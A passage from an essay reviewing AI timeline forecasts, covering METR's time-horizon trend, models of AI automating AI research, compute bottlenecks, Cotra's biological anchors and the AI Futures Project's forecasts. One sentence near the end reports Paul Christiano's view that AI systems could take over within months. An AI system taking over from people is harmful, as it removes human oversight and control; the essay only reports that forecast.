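This calculation depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and the doubling time is better measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at 131 days per doubling that would move the date by only about five months. The analysis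 couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time.

The faster doubling is a problem for the model as well as for its forecast. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, then compute, measured in orders of magnitude, should have grown about one and a half times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period. The data on training compute show nothing like that. One possible explanation is the rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Another is that models were passing through a range of METR's scale where longer tasks are not much harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A third possibility is that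 AI had started to speed up AI research, which the model excludes.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately did not model AI systems that do AI research, and say that their model holds only until AI can accelerate progress without more compute. Genewein and colleagues think a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could make progress faster than exponential. They expect something to slow it down eventually, but say nobody knows when.

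Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates whether the loop could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It uses the same equation for progress as Whitfill and colleagues, but replaces experimental compute with research output:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

R is the combined work of people and AI, so it rises as AI improves and A rises. Experimental compute, by contrast, grows only if somebody buys more chips.

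Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires both. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

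The test for efficiency is whether it grows faster than research input has grown:

efficiency ratio = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are growth rates in natural logarithms, equivalent to 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. A ratio above 1 means that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the work a chip can do, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, and the rest goes to three estimates of training efficiency.

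The ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but it takes more steps to calculate. Tadepalli starts with a time horizon that doubles every 131 days and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the research that still needs people. That estimate uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and other plausible choices give anything from 30% to 73%. The 46% comes from Whitfill and colleagues, and in their model even software progress depends on experimental compute. If they are right, that progress wouldn't continue for long with a fixed number of chips.

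Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from a range for each input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because the ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree and many of those estimates are poor. The simulations are more useful for showing which input matters. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress,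 but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The evidence favours 2- to 5-fold annual progress in training algorithms at the frontier. If the efficiency of running models improves at a similar rate, the efficiency ratio is between 0.8 and 1.9, which leaves the question open.

### How much research AI does already

Developers published much more about this in 2026, but their measures are hard to compare. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

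Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, while laboratory staff give AI whatever they are working on, including jobs that may be impossible. But a model of AI progress in which AI does research depends on how well AI handles those messier tasks, so if these figures are right, Tadepalli's estimate of how much research AI has automated is probably too high.

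METR found a similar weakness. In November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

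Some evidence also points to a large effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI may well write longer code. METR had access to internal evidence for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

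### Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

Doubling what researchers get done doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because they may have to wait for chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. If it is above 1, a developer with enough researchers can keep making progress with few chips.

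Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for research labour and compute at AI companies. When they counted all research compute, it was 2.58, which would let AI researchers accelerate progress even with a fixed number of chips. When they accounted for the fact that experiments at the scale of the largest models need more compute each year, it was −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error. Both estimates are uncertain because data on compute and wages were limited. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

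Tadepalli also treats compute differently from Whitfill and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between compute for running AI researchers, compute for their experiments and compute for training new models. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop. Tadepalli models the first and acknowledges that the model omits experimental compute, potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments.

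By Tadepalli's own figures, including the omitted experimental compute would raise the growth of research input from 0.86 to 1.15 a year in natural logarithms. The efficiency ratio would then fall from 1.07 to 0.8 (0.92 ÷ 1.15), and the loop would no longer sustain itself. This calculation gives compute about two thirds of the weight and labour a third. Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two thirds, although both papers cite the same Epoch AI article for the weights. Doubling researchers' output would multiply total research input by about 1.6 with Whitfill and colleagues' weights, compared with about 1.3 with Tadepalli's.

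Anson Ho, in a review for Epoch AI, also leans towards a strong bottleneck. Published estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many of them are based on too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which makes an acceleration look less likely than it is. They also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research, which has the opposite effect. One of the people who trained GPT-4.5 said many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho expects AI to speed up research but puts only about a 15% chance on software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year. Better data, such as new environments for reinforcement learning, might be a way around the bottleneck, because the gains from it may depend less on scale.

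Several kinds of evidence could help decide the question. Ho suggests repeating comparisons of old and new algorithms with much larger training runs, which would show whether improvements found in small experiments hold at larger scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace compute. A developer could run a similar test by giving some teams more chips and others more AI assistance, then comparing how much each team improves a model. Ho also wants to see what happens to algorithmic progress when researchers run short of compute. If progress continued at the same pace while AI did more of the work, that would be strong evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model.

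For now, the extreme versions of both views look unlikely. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, compute can't be the only input to algorithmic progress, though the redactions make the doubling hard to verify. On the other hand, researchers at the laboratories report that they need large experiments. Developers also use far more compute for research than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if small experiments were enough.

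### How much a spending forecast matters

If algorithmic progress follows compute, a spending forecast matters much more than it seems to when the inputs vary one at a time. When algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes about five years longer if spending grows 1.41-fold a year than if it grows 3.5-fold. When algorithmic progress speeds up and slows down in proportion to compute, the difference is 13 or 14 years.

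If AI can do nearly all the research, how useful a spending forecast is depends on the efficiency ratio. The next table uses Tadepalli's equations to estimate how long it would take to close a gap of four orders of magnitude with a fixed number of chips. It assumes that efficiency is the limiting factor and initially improves threefold a year, that better efficiency counts fully towards effective compute, and that λ is 0.5.

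| Efficiency ratio | Years with no new chips |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.07 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 |

If the ratio is 2, a collapse in spending after AI takes over the research would hardly delay transformative AI, but if the ratio is 0.8, developers would still need many more chips to get there within a decade. Spending before then matters in either case, because it affects how soon AI can take over the research and how many chips it has to work with.

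The two views differ little about the next two years because developers are already building the data centres they will use until late 2028. After that, a spending forecast is much less useful if AI is doing most of the research and no longer needs ever larger experiments.

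## Do forecasts still need an estimate of the brain?

Several recent forecasts of advanced AI don't use the brain. They start from how well AI systems already perform and estimate how much better they have to get. These methods still need figures for compute and spending, and forecasters still have to decide what level of performance counts as advanced AI. That decision replaces brain size in the calculation, and it is hard to make for similar reasons.

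### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, argues that Cotra's whole method was a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing how much computation the brain does hardly helps in estimating how much a machine needs, because the two use computation so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks people see the mistake in that case because they know something about how brains and chips use energy, and that they would see it just as easily with computation if they knew how brains and future AI systems used it.

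In his view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute building one takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph, and the forecast is useless unless the other two are also known.

Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady halving couldn't represent it. If that rate were right, a team limited to designs from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold gap between transformers and LSTMs, which supports him on this point, though their experiments were far smaller than GPT-2.

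He also thought Cotra's estimate was predictably too high, because researchers keep looking for routes that need less compute than the one she described. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks how he can know this if the estimate is uninformative. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair. He holds that the anchors provide very little information about dates, and he expects AGI sooner than Cotra did for separate reasons.

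### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he called it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, until some combination of them could automate enough of science to be transformative.

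He still found the anchors useful as a bound. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. Those runs would train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. Researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then.

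| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The bound holds only if something like Cotra's brute-force training would eventually work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's real disagreement was over whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT was a strong contender.

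### How the two arguments have held up

Karnofsky was closer to right about whether the method would keep working. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-3, and they are still large transformers that first learn to predict text. But developers also changed parts of the method, so nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described. One change was the adoption of mixture-of-experts models, which Yudkowsky had named as the kind of modest advance that could make Cotra's calculations obsolete, though he said he didn't expect them to succeed. They are now standard, and they did undermine her conversion from speed to parameter count.

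Yudkowsky was closer on dates. He argued that if AGI came as early as 2025, researchers might build it with a method some of them already knew, and Cotra's model would have been wrong. If it came around 2040, they would have found a method she hadn't imagined. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the first scenario is coming true and that his reasoning for a date before 2050 was basically right. I give his argument limited credit, because AGI hasn't arrived and the argument gave no way to tell whether it would come in 2027 or 2040.

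Karnofsky's floor of 10% by 2036 looks sensible and, if anything, too cautious, but his ceiling of 50% looks too low, since several forecasters now expect comparable milestones well before then. The anchors could never have justified that ceiling by themselves, because an upper bound on the compute requirement limits how late AI is likely to arrive, not how early. Cotra's alternative runs didn't give early enough dates either. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their medians as 2040 with her aggressive inputs and 2090 with her conservative ones. Nobody can check Karnofsky's claims about 2060 and 2100 for decades.

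### Did a new paradigm arrive?

In the 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander wrote that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected hadn't happened. He noted that the pace had changed once since Cotra's forecast, around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but thought the change was too small to count.

A critic of the retrospective disagreed and called this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic said that each main GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Because progress continued anyway, the critic argued, capability no longer depended on training compute in the way Cotra's model assumes. Another reader replied that long reasoning had added about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger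 training runs for long.

Alexander seems right about the size of the change. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks about as much as one order of magnitude more training compute would have. In Cotra's forecast, training compute had to grow by about 12 orders of magnitude.

The critic's other argument is harder to answer. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well, but only if each guess has some connection to the truth. For example, if five numbers are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. The critic thought the evolution anchor plainly had no such connection, since most of its computation takes place in nematodes, and that this should have cast doubt on whatever process produced the other anchors.

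Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave the middle one. The critic compares this to an economist who allows for the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. The comparison is deliberately unfair, and a bad outer anchor doesn't prove that the middle one is bad. But the forecast then rests on the medium-horizon anchor, which events since 2020 have barely tested.

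### Why the anchors are hard to test

A forecaster can test each anchor by comparing its median with the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the run has passed the median and transformative AI hasn't appeared, that counts against the anchor. Because the medians are for 2020 algorithms, the forecaster first has to work out how much compute the run would have needed with those algorithms to get the same result.

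For Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at 5e26 FLOP and which came out five years after Cotra's report, the conversion is

2020-equivalent compute = 5e26 × (yearly algorithmic progress)^5

The next table is illustrative arithmetic, and nobody has measured the numbers in its third column.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Compared with Cotra's medians |
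|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 | 1.6e28 | Just above the lifetime anchor (1e28) |
| 3-fold | 243 | 1.2e29 | Between lifetime and short horizon |
| 5-fold | 3,125 | 1.6e30 | Between lifetime and short horizon |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 5e31 | Above short horizon (1e31) |
| 50-fold | 310 million | 1.6e35 | Above medium horizon (3e34) |

Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, and the answer varies by seven orders of magnitude across it. At the low end, Grok 4 has barely passed the anchor that requires the least compute. At the high end, it has passed four of the six anchors, including the one that dominates Cotra's forecast, which would cast serious doubt on her method.

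The high end is less believable because the fastest estimates mostly describe catch-up progress. A range of 2- to 5-fold is more defensible for the frontier, and in that range Grok 4 is well short of the short-horizon median. The test then applies only to the lifetime anchor.

Even a precise conversion wouldn't settle much. Each anchor is a wide distribution, so a run that passes the median covers only half of the anchor's probability. A defender of the anchor could also say the compute was sufficient but the data or the training environment wasn't.

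### Measuring the distance from human text

Crox had already moved away from biology by basing the compute requirement on the share of AI research that models could automate. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, bases the requirement on how well language models imitate human writing.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. If the judge needs more text than a typical scientific paper contains, the model counts as being as good at science as a person. The method also assumes that automating science would be transformative.

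The Chinchilla scaling law gives the amount of text a perfect judge would need to distinguish a model from a human, given the model's training compute. People use evidence less efficiently, so Epoch AI multiplied the result by a "human slowdown factor". If a perfect judge can identify the machine after 25 moves of chess and the factor is 10, a human judge needs 250 moves.

The remaining steps resemble Cotra's model. Epoch AI projected algorithmic progress, the price of computation and the share of world output that a developer might spend on a training run, then calculated when a developer could afford the compute. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the data behind the Chinchilla law, and correcting them makes the projected dates earlier.

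The slowdown factor and the length of text replace brain size, and the requirement is extremely sensitive to both. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model's avoidable prediction error falls with both its parameters and its data at an exponent of 0.37, the figure that controlled experiments give for data. If a developer increases both together, the error falls as training compute to the power of 0.185. The text a judge needs is inversely proportional to that error, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes

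10^(1 ÷ 0.185) ≈ 10^5.4 ≈ 250,000 times the compute

A tenfold error in the brain's speed changes Cotra's requirement by a factor of about 63. The length of a typical paper is much easier to find than the brain's speed, but the slowdown factor isn't. Epoch AI proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor but did not run one.

The method also assumes that if a judge can't tell a model's text from a scientist's, the text is as good as the scientist's. But a judge may recognise a model by its style even when its science is excellent, so the Direct Approach is better at giving an upper bound than a date. Karnofsky said the same of the anchors.

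### Extending the trend in time horizons

Another approach is to extend METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do until it reaches some chosen length. This needs no explicit figure for compute, algorithms or spending, because the trend already reflects all of them. It therefore assumes that they will keep growing together as they have, and the forecast would fail if compute growth slowed.

The doubling time has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and uses METR's shorter and longer doubling times.

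| Time horizon that counts as enough | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |

The choice of threshold seems to matter surprisingly little. Raising it from a month to three years makes it 35 times as long, but at the faster rate this moves the date by less than two years.

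That is reassuring only if METR's tasks represent the work that matters. In Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal research tasks, the horizon was 133 times shorter than the benchmark trend implied. Making up that difference would take seven more doublings, or about two and a half years at the faster rate. A model could need a horizon of a century on well-defined software problems before anyone would trust it to run a laboratory, and for some kinds of work no finite horizon may be enough.

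The doubling time may also keep shrinking. Going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one hour to two, if the skills needed for long projects are mostly the same. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a single parameter for this effect could move the date of automated coding in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2049. That shift is about as large as the one from Carlsmith's full range of brain estimates, even with slow growth in compute.

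### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's. The first milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The model still includes a compute requirement, measured in effective compute, that the forecasters have to choose. They originally chose it by picking a time horizon. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they cut the horizon they considered sufficient from three years to one. This change and a faster doubling time helped move Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

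By August they had come to distrust this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it's unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two alternatives. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

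months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these numbers, the Automated Coder arrives after 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, in May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
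| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Changing the threshold, which is pure judgement, moves the date by only four months, while changing the estimate of today's uplift moves it by more than two and a half years. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Better studies can at least narrow this kind of disagreement, but they could never do so for the compute used by evolution.

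The other alternative is to extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster then has to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

Compute and spending still affect the dates in every version, because they determine how fast effective compute grows. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. They didn't simply delay the scenario's dates in proportion, because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. Halstead noted in August that the model's input data dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more capital spending. But a note in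 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines capability.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In August, all three forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence. Their dates for the Automated Coder assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
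|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 10% to 90% range spans a little over three years, while Lifland's spans 43 years. Most of the difference is at the late end. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data, while Kokotajlo became more confident because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same answer.

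That kind of agreement deserves some suspicion. In 2022 an Astral Codex Ten post pointed out that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to the median on the forecasting site Metaculus, and raised the possibility that they agreed because they were right. Those dates now look too late. The AI Futures forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their choice of inputs, though they tried not to look at the results first.

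Their forecast changed within three months. In its study of Anthropic, METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company replace all its human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They hadn't worked out why their model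 had been wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of the new dates too.

Others moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) collects several revised forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

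Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. METR's findings on how much AI speeds up AI research can't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else. That step may depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster programming doesn't provide. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a forecast that attributes the acceleration to AI will give too early a date, and spending on compute matters more than the new methods suggest.

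Forecasts based on older evidence give later dates. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models fall in the 2030s. AI researchers answering the latest large survey in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so the choice of milestone alone changed their estimate by 69 years.

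### Has the uncertainty shrunk?

Forecasts of when AI will automate programming probably no longer need an estimate of the brain. Forecasters can measure how much AI helps engineers today, and they find out within months whether they were wrong. Cotra's estimate of the compute required spanned 22 orders of magnitude and gave forecasters no such feedback.

Much of the uncertainty about transformative AI is now about how research skill carries over to other work, rather than how much compute is required. Cotra had one large unknown, the compute requirement, which covered all the progress needed to get from 2020's models to an AI that could transform the economy. The newer methods measure the first part of that progress well and leave the rest to judgement. Lifland's 90% date of 2070 for the Automated Coder alone suggests that even the first part isn't settled.

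An estimate of the brain adds almost nothing to a forecast for 2027 or 2030, because direct evidence about current systems is much better. It becomes more useful if progress stalls. A forecaster who thinks today's methods won't reach transformative AI can't extend a trend in time horizons or uplift, and has to ask how much more compute a different approach might need. The anchors would be one of the few places to start, because the brain is still the only working example of general intelligence at the human level, but all of Yudkowsky's objections would still apply.
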